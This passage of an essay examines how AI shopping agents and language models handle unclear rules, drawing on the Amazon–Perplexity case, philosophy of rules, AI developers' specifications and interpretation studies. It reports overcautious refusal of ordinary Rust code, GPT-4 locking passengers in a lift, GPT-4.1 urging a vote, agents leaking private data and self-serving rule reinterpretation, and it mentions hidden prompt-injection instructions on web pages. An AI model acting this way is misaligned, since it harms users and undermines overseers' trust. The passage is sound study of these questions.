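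The case strongly supports the claim that agents meet unsettled questions before any authority has ruled. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Smith's opinion was the first from a federal appeals court on whether users' agents may enter online platforms. By then, Comet had been shopping for months. A developer could prevent many such cases by letting its agent visit only stores that have agreed to admit it, but the agent would be much less useful and some cases would remain. For example, a store that welcomes agents may let customers keep an item in the basket for an hour while they make up their minds. An agent comparing prices could hold fifty kettles at once for a woman who isn't looking at them, and nobody has told it whether that counts as making up one's mind.

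### Rules for applying rules

A rule added to clarify another rule can itself need interpretation. Suppose the developer tells the shopping agent that access is unauthorized if the owner has clearly refused it. The agent must then determine whether a pop-up notice or a sentence deep in the terms of service counts as a clear refusal. If the developer adds that a refusal is clear when a reasonable visitor would notice it, the agent must determine who counts as a reasonable visitor, because a program can take a fraction of a second to read a sentence that hardly any human customer would reach.

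Immanuel Kant described this regress in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Any general instruction for applying rules would be one more rule, and applying it would again take judgment. He concluded that judgment is a talent people can practice but can't learn from instructions, and that a doctor or a judge may know all the right rules and still misapply them. Hart made the same point about law in 1961, noting that the rules for interpreting statutes also use general words that need interpreting.

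In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a different lesson from the regress. If every use of a rule required an interpretation, nobody could follow one. But people follow signposts without interpreting them, because they have learned to. Software is an even clearer example. The agent needs neither a further rule nor judgment to obey a line of code that makes it leave any site on a list of 500 addresses.

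That is a good objection to the claim that every rule needs judgment, but the regress argument needs only the weaker claim that no rule in general words comes with complete instructions for its use. The code works because the developer has replaced "unauthorized" with "on the list", and somebody had to judge which addresses belonged there. When a new store opens, the program will still run, but the list may be wrong. A developer can remove the general words, but the agent is then following a different rule, which may not always serve the purpose of the old one.

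If judgment only means deciding what the rules leave undecided, an agent that tosses a coin in those cases uses judgment. The argument shows only that the agent will sometimes do something its rules did not determine, not that it will decide well or that it has any special moral faculty.

### Substitutes for judgment

A developer who distrusts the agent's judgment can use detailed definitions to leave as little to it as possible. For decades, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that search engines and other automated visitors, known as crawlers, should avoid. The developer could define unauthorized access as access that this file disallows, which would give a quick, uniform answer for millions of sites. In September 2026, however, Search Engine Journal found that Amazon's file blocked 99 named agents from the whole site. Muse was not among them, because Meta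 had not published a name for it. For unnamed crawlers, the file left the product pages open but disallowed the cart, sign-in and account pages. If the agent counts as a crawler, which is still unsettled, it could follow the definition and look at kettles but not buy one. The definition also rewards developers who don't name their agents.

A more promising definition follows Smith's opinion and treats an agent as the user if it runs on the user's machine. This settles Comet's case, at least for browsers that work as the court understood. But a store owner has little reason to care where an agent runs, so if Comet and Muse press the same buttons for the same customer, it seems odd that only one of them should be trespassing.

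The developer can adopt a closure rule instead of defining every case. This is a default for whatever the other rules leave unclear, such as letting an agent do anything not clearly forbidden. Criminal courts apply a version of this default, the rule of lenity, when they read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. Smith relied on it as additional support for his ruling. But he noted that it applies only to a law that "is truly ambiguous", so a judge must first decide whether the law is ambiguous. A company that profits from its agent's purchases may also find ambiguity more often than it should.

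The opposite default is for the agent to leave whenever authorization is unclear. This is safe for store owners, and it usually does the user little harm if she only wants a kettle. It could harm her more if she is running out of medicine, or if her eyesight is too poor to use the site without an agent. It also lets an owner keep agents out by creating doubt about whether they are authorized. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, told the appeals court in a brief with two civil liberties groups that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). A closure rule therefore always favours somebody, even when it looks merely cautious.

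Both defaults also depend on the agent noticing that a case is unclear. Suppose an agent visits 1,000 stores, and its right to enter is unclear at 20 of them. If it recognises 80% of the unclear cases and wrongly doubts 5% of the clear ones, it will have doubts about 65 stores, 49 of which are clear. Those unnecessary doubts may be tolerable. The four unclear stores it misses are a worse problem, because it will treat them as ordinary cases and no closure rule will help. The developer can make the agent more suspicious, but then it will interrupt more often over clear cases.

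Deferring to the law lets an agent use the work of people whose job is to decide such questions, but the law on this question was changing. An agent that followed the news would have learned on 10 March 2026 that a judge had ordered Comet to stop shopping on Amazon, and a week later, from Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), that the order was on hold. In August it would have learned that the user counted as the one accessing the store, but only under two computer-crime laws. It would still not know whether the user breaks her agreement with Amazon by sending an agent. Agents also can't all wait for a ruling, because someone has to act before a court can rule.

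The developer told the agent to respect property, and people can fail to do that without committing a crime. If a guest uses his host's computer after the host has asked him not to, he is behaving badly whether or not a court would call it hacking.

Asking a human seems better, but it matters which human. The user can say how much she wants the kettle and whether she will risk losing her account, since she accepted Amazon's terms, but she can't give permission on Amazon's behalf. Amazon has already refused by barring agents, but it isn't neutral either. It made more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages, and it has its own shopping agent. The agent's developer wants customers. None of them can settle the moral question by answering. Asking the user still does some good, because she can decide what to do about her account if the agent explains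 that the store bars agents and what might happen if it continues.

Finally, the developer can give the agent a store of decided cases and tell it to follow the closest one. The appeals court had two plausible candidates for the closest case. In the first, Power Ventures sent messages through its users' Facebook accounts and lost because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied that decision to AI agents before Amazon sued. In the second, BrandTotal offered a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to users' computers, and a court held that this was not access to Facebook's computers.

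Perplexity resembled Power Ventures because it ignored a clear refusal, and it resembled BrandTotal because the data reached the user's computer first. Smith thought neither case was a perfect analogue. A larger collection of cases would make a close match more likely, but the agent would still have to know which similarities matter. The decision about Comet is now in the collection, and Muse may be the next agent to need it.

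A sensible developer would combine these methods. Definitions could cover the ordinary stores, legal rulings and decided cases could cover some of the others, and the agent could ask the user about much of what remains. The agent would then need judgment mainly to recognise when a store is unusual enough to ask about. This is a modest task, but no list of unusual features can cover every case.

### Whether the agent should act on its own judgment

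The five-step argument doesn't imply that the agent should act on its own view of what is right. A new bank clerk needs judgment to notice that an elderly customer's large transfer looks strange, but the bank can still tell him to refer all strange transfers to his manager, even those he feels sure are harmless. Similarly, the shopping agent might judge that its right to enter a store is unclear, then stop and tell the woman without deciding whether it is more like a browser or a housekeeper.

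There is a strong case for limiting the agent in this way with firm rules, because people can plan around them. If agents never enter a store that has refused them, owners know that a refusal will work, and customers know which shops to visit themselves. Other people can also check whether the agent has obeyed. An auditor can count the barred stores an agent entered last month, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent weighed the interests of owners and customers reasonably. Checking is especially important for a popular agent because it makes the same kind of decision a vast number of times, and its copies may all make the same mistake, whereas human shoppers' mistakes vary.

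Firm rules also protect against self-serving interpretations. Developers usually train agents to finish tasks, and a finished purchase may earn the developer money. An agent that may decide whether it counts as the user can finish more purchases by deciding that it does. This can happen without dishonesty, since people also find it easy to believe that an inconvenient rule doesn't apply to them. A rule written before anyone knows which purchase is at stake is harder to reinterpret in this way.

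The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two approaches in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, fixes what is allowed before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves much of that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards. A rule costs more to write but less to apply, so it tends to be worth writing when the same situation arises often. Suppose a detailed rule about agents and stores costs $500,000 more to write than a general instruction, and saves ten cents' worth of deliberation and checking on each shopping trip. The savings would cover the extra cost after five million trips.

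Kaplow's reasoning favours judgment for situations that seldom arise, since detailed rules for them are wasteful. But a new situation may not stay rare when an agent is widely used. One that nobody had considered on Friday may have come up a hundred thousand times by Monday. It may therefore be best for the agent to use judgment only temporarily, noticing the new kind of case and stopping while people write a rule for it. Kaplow's distinction is about when somebody decides, so judgment would still be necessary, but the person who writes the rule would do most of it in advance.

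Firm rules still give the wrong result in cases their writers overlooked. For example, a rule against entering any store that refuses "automated tools" would keep a blind woman's agent out of a store whose owner was thinking only of companies that copy his prices. If the owner would gladly have let her in, following the rule protects nobody. Whether to accept such mistakes depends on how common and serious they are compared with the mistakes an agent would make using its own judgment.

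In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the instructions people give an AI system to a contract, since neither can cover every situation. Suppose an employer pays a worker to move boxes across a room and doesn't mention the vase in the way. The worker walks around it because he knows what other people expect and how a court or his employer would react if he broke it. A robot that has learned only about boxes may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that developers should build systems that can draw on social norms and legal practice, as the worker does.

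This is more restrained than letting an agent act on its own moral opinions, because the agent tries to predict what the community would accept. It works very well for vases but less well for the shopping agent, since a district judge and three appeals judges disagreed, and people who shop online may never have thought about the matter. Accurately predicting disagreement is still useful, because the agent can then recognize that the case is unclear and ask the user or choose something easy to undo, such as putting the kettle in the basket without paying.

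### Moor and Johnson on what computers should decide

In 1979 Moor considered which decisions people should leave to computers. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had argued a few years earlier that some tasks should never go to a computer, but Moor thought the question was mostly empirical. If a computer had a good enough record at diagnosing a disease, he saw no reason to ignore its diagnosis just because it came from a computer. He made an exception for human values and goals, which he thought computers should never choose.

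The shopping agent illustrates Johnson's 2025 objection that values are already part of the decisions computers make. The agent may have to choose between a cheaper kettle and one that arrives tomorrow. Amazon complained, among other things, that Comet did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery, which can reduce the number of shipments. An agent that always picks the fastest delivery puts the woman's time ahead of fuel and packaging, even if nobody intended that. If it treats the owner's refusal as decisive, it puts his control over his store ahead of her freedom to shop as she likes.

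Moor could answer that choosing values differs from applying them. On this view, the woman and the developer have decided that price, speed and property matter, and the agent only works out what follows. This is right for easy choices. In a muddle, though, applying the value of property partly means deciding what that value protects, and Johnson's objection is then hard to avoid. Perhaps the most defensible version of Moor's restriction is that people should be able to see and change how an agent has ranked their values, which would be possible even if the agent can't avoid ranking them.

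Moor (2006) later distinguished four kinds of machine in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*. An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose use has moral consequences, such as software that affects people's privacy. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine or an autopilot, has safety and reliability built into it. An explicit ethical agent can represent moral principles and reason about them. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness and free will, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever be one.

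A shopping agent that leaves any site on a fixed list is an implicit ethical agent. An agent is at least trying to be an explicit one if it reads a store's notice, considers the instruction to avoid unauthorized access and works out whether the notice applies to it. The five-step argument requires roughly this explicit kind of agency, and it gives no reason to think an agent needs consciousness. Moor wanted people to develop explicit agents, which fits his 1979 view if the agents reason from values people have chosen. But he saw serious obstacles, including the lack of an agreed moral theory and the difficulty of giving machines enough common sense to recognise harm. Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots and most agents, can discuss a store's notice fluently, but this doesn't show that they recognise the cases that matter.

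### The documents of Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have had to decide how much to leave to their models' judgment, and some publish model specifications, which are documents stating how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its specification for the Claude models a constitution. In the January 2026 version, the company generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain its reasons so that Claude can extend them to new cases. It makes exceptions for a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic keeps these rules firm because predictability matters more when mistakes are very serious, and because clever people may try to argue Claude out of its commitments.

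Anthropic intends even these prohibitions to be firm only in clear cases, where Claude would knowingly do the forbidden thing or thinks this quite likely, and leaves more doubtful cases to judgment. It also tells Claude to interpret the constitution in the way that makes the document most coherent. Kant would have recognised this as a rule for applying rules, and Claude needs judgment to apply it.

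OpenAI's Model Spec is built more like a legal code. In the versions published in late 2025, rules that only OpenAI can change come first, then the instructions of companies that build products with its models, and then those of users. Many other principles are defaults that companies or users may override. The spec has a closure rule that the model should do nothing if two of the highest rules conflict. But OpenAI asks its models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as their wording, and to work out what people probably meant, so the spec also leaves a good deal to judgment.

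The two approaches are closer in practice than this suggests, at least for agents. Anthropic asks Claude to keep to conventional behaviour unless it has a very strong reason not to, and to prefer raising a concern or declining a task over anything more drastic. It also warns Claude against concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply just because that would let it finish a task. OpenAI wants its models to stay within limits the user has agreed to and to be careful about actions that are hard to reverse. An agent following either document would probably tell the woman that the store bars agents and ask if she wants to buy the kettle somewhere else.

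Neither company, however, has decided whether the agent counts as the user or as a stranger. Both tell their models to treat text on a web page as information rather than as an order. This is sensible, because a criminal can hide an instruction on a page for every agent to send him its user's card number. But a store's notice that agents must leave is also text on a web page. The agent has to decide whether the notice is a trick to ignore or more like a sign on a shop door, which polite visitors obey even though they don't work for the shopkeeper.

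## What language models do when a rule is unclear

An agent that buys something from a store that bars agents may be in a muddle about whether the ban covers a customer's own assistant. Or it may understand the ban but give more weight to its user's need, which is a conflict between clear values. It may also be disobeying its developer's clear instruction to leave every store that bars agents. A clearer rule might prevent the muddle, but it wouldn't stop an agent that already ignores clear rules. Experiments on language models seldom separate these failures, so readers have to work out which one each result concerns.

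### Models that share a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew random pairs of these values and had models write requests that set the two against each other. In one request, a manager wants a punchy paragraph telling his board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The researchers counted disagreement as high when the standard deviation of the scores reached 1.5, as it would if six models scored 1 and six scored 4. Most of the models diverged substantially on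 more than 70,000 requests.

That figure reveals little about unclear rules, because the four companies want their models to behave differently. A comparison of five OpenAI models reveals more, because all five are supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Three evaluator models checked each answer against the document. By majority vote, they found all five answers non-compliant or doubtful in 9.7 per cent of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, and in 0.7 per cent of those on which they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues reason that if models give very different answers and none complies, the fault probably lies in the document.

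Sometimes two rules conflicted, though each was easy enough to understand. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have good intentions, and also to withhold dangerous help. If a question has both a legitimate research use and a harmful one, answering may break the safety rule and refusing may break the rule about good intentions.

Other cases were closer to a conceptual muddle. A parent with only a high-school diploma asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. One evaluator, OpenAI's o3, passed the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it unreliable. Both were applying a requirement of factual accuracy, but the document did not specify whether omissions can make an account inaccurate.

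The evaluators often differed in this way. Each flagged between 35 and 48 per cent of the answers as problematic. They agreed about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent if they had judged at random at those rates. That is a little over two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The choice of evaluator therefore greatly affects the results. The share of requests on which all five models failed rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent if an objection from any one of the three evaluators is enough to fail an answer.

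Some of the answers have simple explanations. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, GPT-4.1 told him to vote for Joe Biden. This looks like disobedience, since OpenAI doesn't want its models to push an agenda. Several of the larger models misapplied a clear concept when they refused to write "unsafe" code in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is the name of an ordinary feature.

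Zhang and colleagues built their requests out of opposing values, so conflicts were bound to be common. The percentages therefore do not show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. The models only wrote replies, so nothing they did had consequences for anyone.

### Rewriting the rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures how much different readers of the same rule disagree. The researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into requirements, such as "Your response must respect everyone's privacy". Five openly available models made by Alibaba, Meta and Google then judged whether chatbots' replies in real conversations met each requirement. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models did not all agree in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely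 for humanity's benefit", they did not all agree in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

Some of this dissent could be ordinary error. If each of five models independently misjudged 13 per cent of perfectly clear cases, at least one would dissent about half the time. For dissent to occur in 85 per cent of clear cases, each model would have to be wrong almost a third of the time, which is less plausible. The wording of the rule about humanity's benefit is a better explanation. If a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one, one can only guess whether the recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. This isn't the kind of muddle Moor described, because the recipe involves nothing new and the rule was unclear from the start.

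All five models tended to read rules broadly when they weren't told how to interpret them. He and colleagues give an example of where a broad reading can lead, from a conversation with GPT-4. They told the model that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

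The researchers tried two remedies that lawyers also use. One was to give the models instructions for interpreting rules, such as reading a rule narrowly or in light of its purpose, with twelve adapted from legal practice. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

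The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and a second applied each wording under all twelve instructions to simulate twelve readers. The researchers scored disagreement from 0, when all the simulated readers agreed, to 1, when they split evenly. For a rule that a reply must "respect" everyone's privacy, property and reputation, disagreement averaged 0.345 over 5,000 conversations. After the model changed "respect" to "not infringe upon", the average fell to 0.096. Disagreement fell even more for the other four rules they rewrote.

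This is a large drop for a few changed words, but it may partly come from making the rule easier to satisfy. A pancake recipe obviously doesn't infringe on anyone's privacy, but readers could disagree about whether it respects everyone's privacy. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen wordings with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, He and colleagues accept that readers may agree on something the rule's author did not intend. The new wording also wouldn't settle whether the insurer infringes on the gardener's privacy by inferring his illness from his public posts.

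### Models as judges

Legal scholars have tested whether models acting as judges follow the law when other considerations pull against it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment simulates an appeal in a war crimes case and varies how sympathetic the defendant seems and whether the lower court's decision fits precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done.

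Posner and Saran tried hard to change this. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it outright to consider sympathy. According to the summary of the work that Posner and Saran (2025) published as *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, it acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. (They had Claude write the summary and edited it lightly.)

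A larger study had similar results. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while the human participants balanced the two. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would do or to consider sympathy, but they remained far more rigid than people. Their decisions also varied much less than people's did.

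In April 2026 Posner lectured on these questions and described another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law a court should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. This did not reassure Posner, who said that law students are rigid too and asked whether anyone would want them to be judges.

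He may be right that experienced judges depart from rules for good reasons, but a judge who is more lenient towards a likeable war criminal isn't obviously showing wisdom. Someone who wants an agent to obey its rules might find GPT-4o's behaviour encouraging. These cases mainly involve a conflict between what the law requires and what would favour the defendant. The models could identify both, and the researchers wanted to know which would prevail.

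These experiments also don't show that models follow a rule's wording when it conflicts with the rule's purpose. A judge can ignore a defendant's hard life and still ask what a ban on vehicles in the park is for. Similarly, a model can apply a rule broadly and still disregard everything outside it, which may explain why the models in these experiments seem so strict while those that He and colleagues tested read rules broadly. The rules also differed, since a court's precedent is usually more specific than an instruction to benefit humanity.

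A federal appeals judge asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the court decided the case on other grounds. Purushothama (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, reports experiments on legal interpretation that should make judges more cautious. Changing a question's format could completely change a model's conclusion, and the models' answers correlated only weakly or moderately with people's. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, likewise argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

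The models' answers change with the format of the question, which is a weakness because how a judge phrases a question doesn't affect whether a trampoline is landscaping. People have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Volunteers who judged rules about shoes and phones answered differently when researchers also asked them about blame.

### Knowing a norm and following it

Privacy tests come closer to an agent's work because some have the model send a message or complete a task instead of giving an opinion. Most use Nissenbaum's idea that information should be shared according to the norms of the setting it came from. In ConfAIde, an early test, models often revealed information in conversation that the setting's norms prohibited (reviewed in *Privacy Conductor*, 2026).

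*PrivacyLens* (2024) tested whether models act on the norms they can state. It turned each norm into a short story and then into a task for an agent with access to someone's messages and files. It asked the model whether sharing a fact would be acceptable, and separately checked whether the model shared it while doing the task. The models did better on the questions than on the tasks. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 per cent of cases and Meta's Llama-3-70B in about 39 per cent.

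A conceptual muddle can't explain a leak if the model has just classified the same fact correctly. Disobedience is a better description, and carelessness may be better still. Asking a model whether to mention a colleague's therapy appointment draws its attention to privacy, but asking it to explain to a client why the colleague missed a meeting does not. People reveal secrets by accident in the same way. Whatever the explanation, developers can't assume that a model that answers privacy questions well will protect the private information in someone's inbox. Both models are old now, and later ones may leak less. *Privacy Conductor* cites work in which training models to reason about the norms of a setting reduced inappropriate disclosure.

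More recent tests are harder. *Capable but Careless* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that operate several applications on a computer screen. An agent has to share some of the information it finds and withhold the rest, so it can't do well by refusing to share anything. No attacker is trying to trick it. The test resembles an assistant's ordinary work much more than a multiple-choice question does, but the designers still have to decide in advance which information the agent should withhold.

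Such tests need an answer key, which researchers have taken from different sources. *Privacy Conductor* lists one test built from American medical privacy law and another from real court decisions. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) objects that statutes and the preferences of crowds of volunteers are only stand-ins for the norms of a setting, and that researchers often leave out the setting's purpose. An answer key made from court rulings also leaves out the cases that nobody has decided yet, since a ruling gives the law at least a provisional answer.

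The harder problem for agents may be that nobody can say which setting they are in. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may work across many settings at once, turn a single instruction into actions on several services, and help shape the norms people later apply to it. Suppose a woman asks her agent to arrange dinner with friends, and the agent learns from her medical messages that one friend can't eat gluten. It could tell the restaurant, as a considerate friend would, or keep quiet, as a doctor's receptionist would. A test that tells the agent which setting it is in can't show how it would make that choice itself.

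### Whether to blame the rule or the model

Models can disagree about a case because the rule is unclear or because some of them judge badly. He and colleagues reduced disagreement by changing only the rule, which is hard to explain if the models were simply incompetent. Zhang and colleagues reviewed their evaluators' disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. But an unclear rule can't explain why models refused to write ordinary Rust code. The instability that Purushothama found could have both causes, since a trivial rewording is most likely to change a judgment that was already close.

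One way to separate the two is to give the same cases to qualified people. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, using essays written for a mock Thai bar examination. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers, using the same official regulation and model answers. The people and the models gave similar marks on ten of the answers, but not on the other five, which all answered one question. Some of those candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decided it. The regulation gives at most 1 mark out of 10 for a right answer with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 for a right answer with good reasoning. It doesn't specify which category applies when the citation is missing.

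This is close to a real muddle, because everyone had the essay and the regulation and the only doubt was which category applied. Two examiners gave these answers roughly 6 to 8 marks and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the range of the two generous examiners, three fell in between, and one came close to the strict examiner without consistently matching him. If the models had split as the examiners did, one could say that they had detected the gap. Models that had written better answers in the same examination were no more likely to favour the strict reading.

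Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that a rule is clear. Zhang and colleagues looked for gaps in OpenAI's document by checking where models disagree, but that method would probably have missed this gap in the Thai regulation. The models may all have learned the same way of reading, perhaps from similar training texts. The study is small, however. Its "majority" is two people, and only three answers raised the difficulty directly. The strict examiner might also have changed their mind after talking to the others.

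There is much better evidence about conflicts between clear values than about conceptual muddles. The evidence about conflicts includes hundreds of thousands of requests and tens of thousands of legal decisions, although nearly all of it concerns what models write rather than what they do. The privacy tests cover disobedience fairly well, at least for older models. The evidence about muddles consists of a few suggestive cases, such as the curriculum without evolution and the missing citation. No experiment here tests a model on a new kind of thing that its rules were not written for.

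Muddles are hard to test because a researcher who wants to score a model needs to know the right answer, and in a muddle people haven't agreed on one. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy, depending on their experience and preferences. Test designers who drop the cases on which their volunteers disagree will also drop most of the muddles.

Researchers could score whether a model notices that a case is unclear. They would need pairs of similar cases, one that the rule settles and one that still divides informed people. A good model would answer the first and express doubt about the second. Zhang and colleagues let their evaluator models answer "ambiguous", and Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes did, for example when it couldn't determine whether a disclaimer made a reply to a sensitive request safe enough. But they were studying OpenAI's document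 and did not test whether the evaluators expressed doubt about the right cases.
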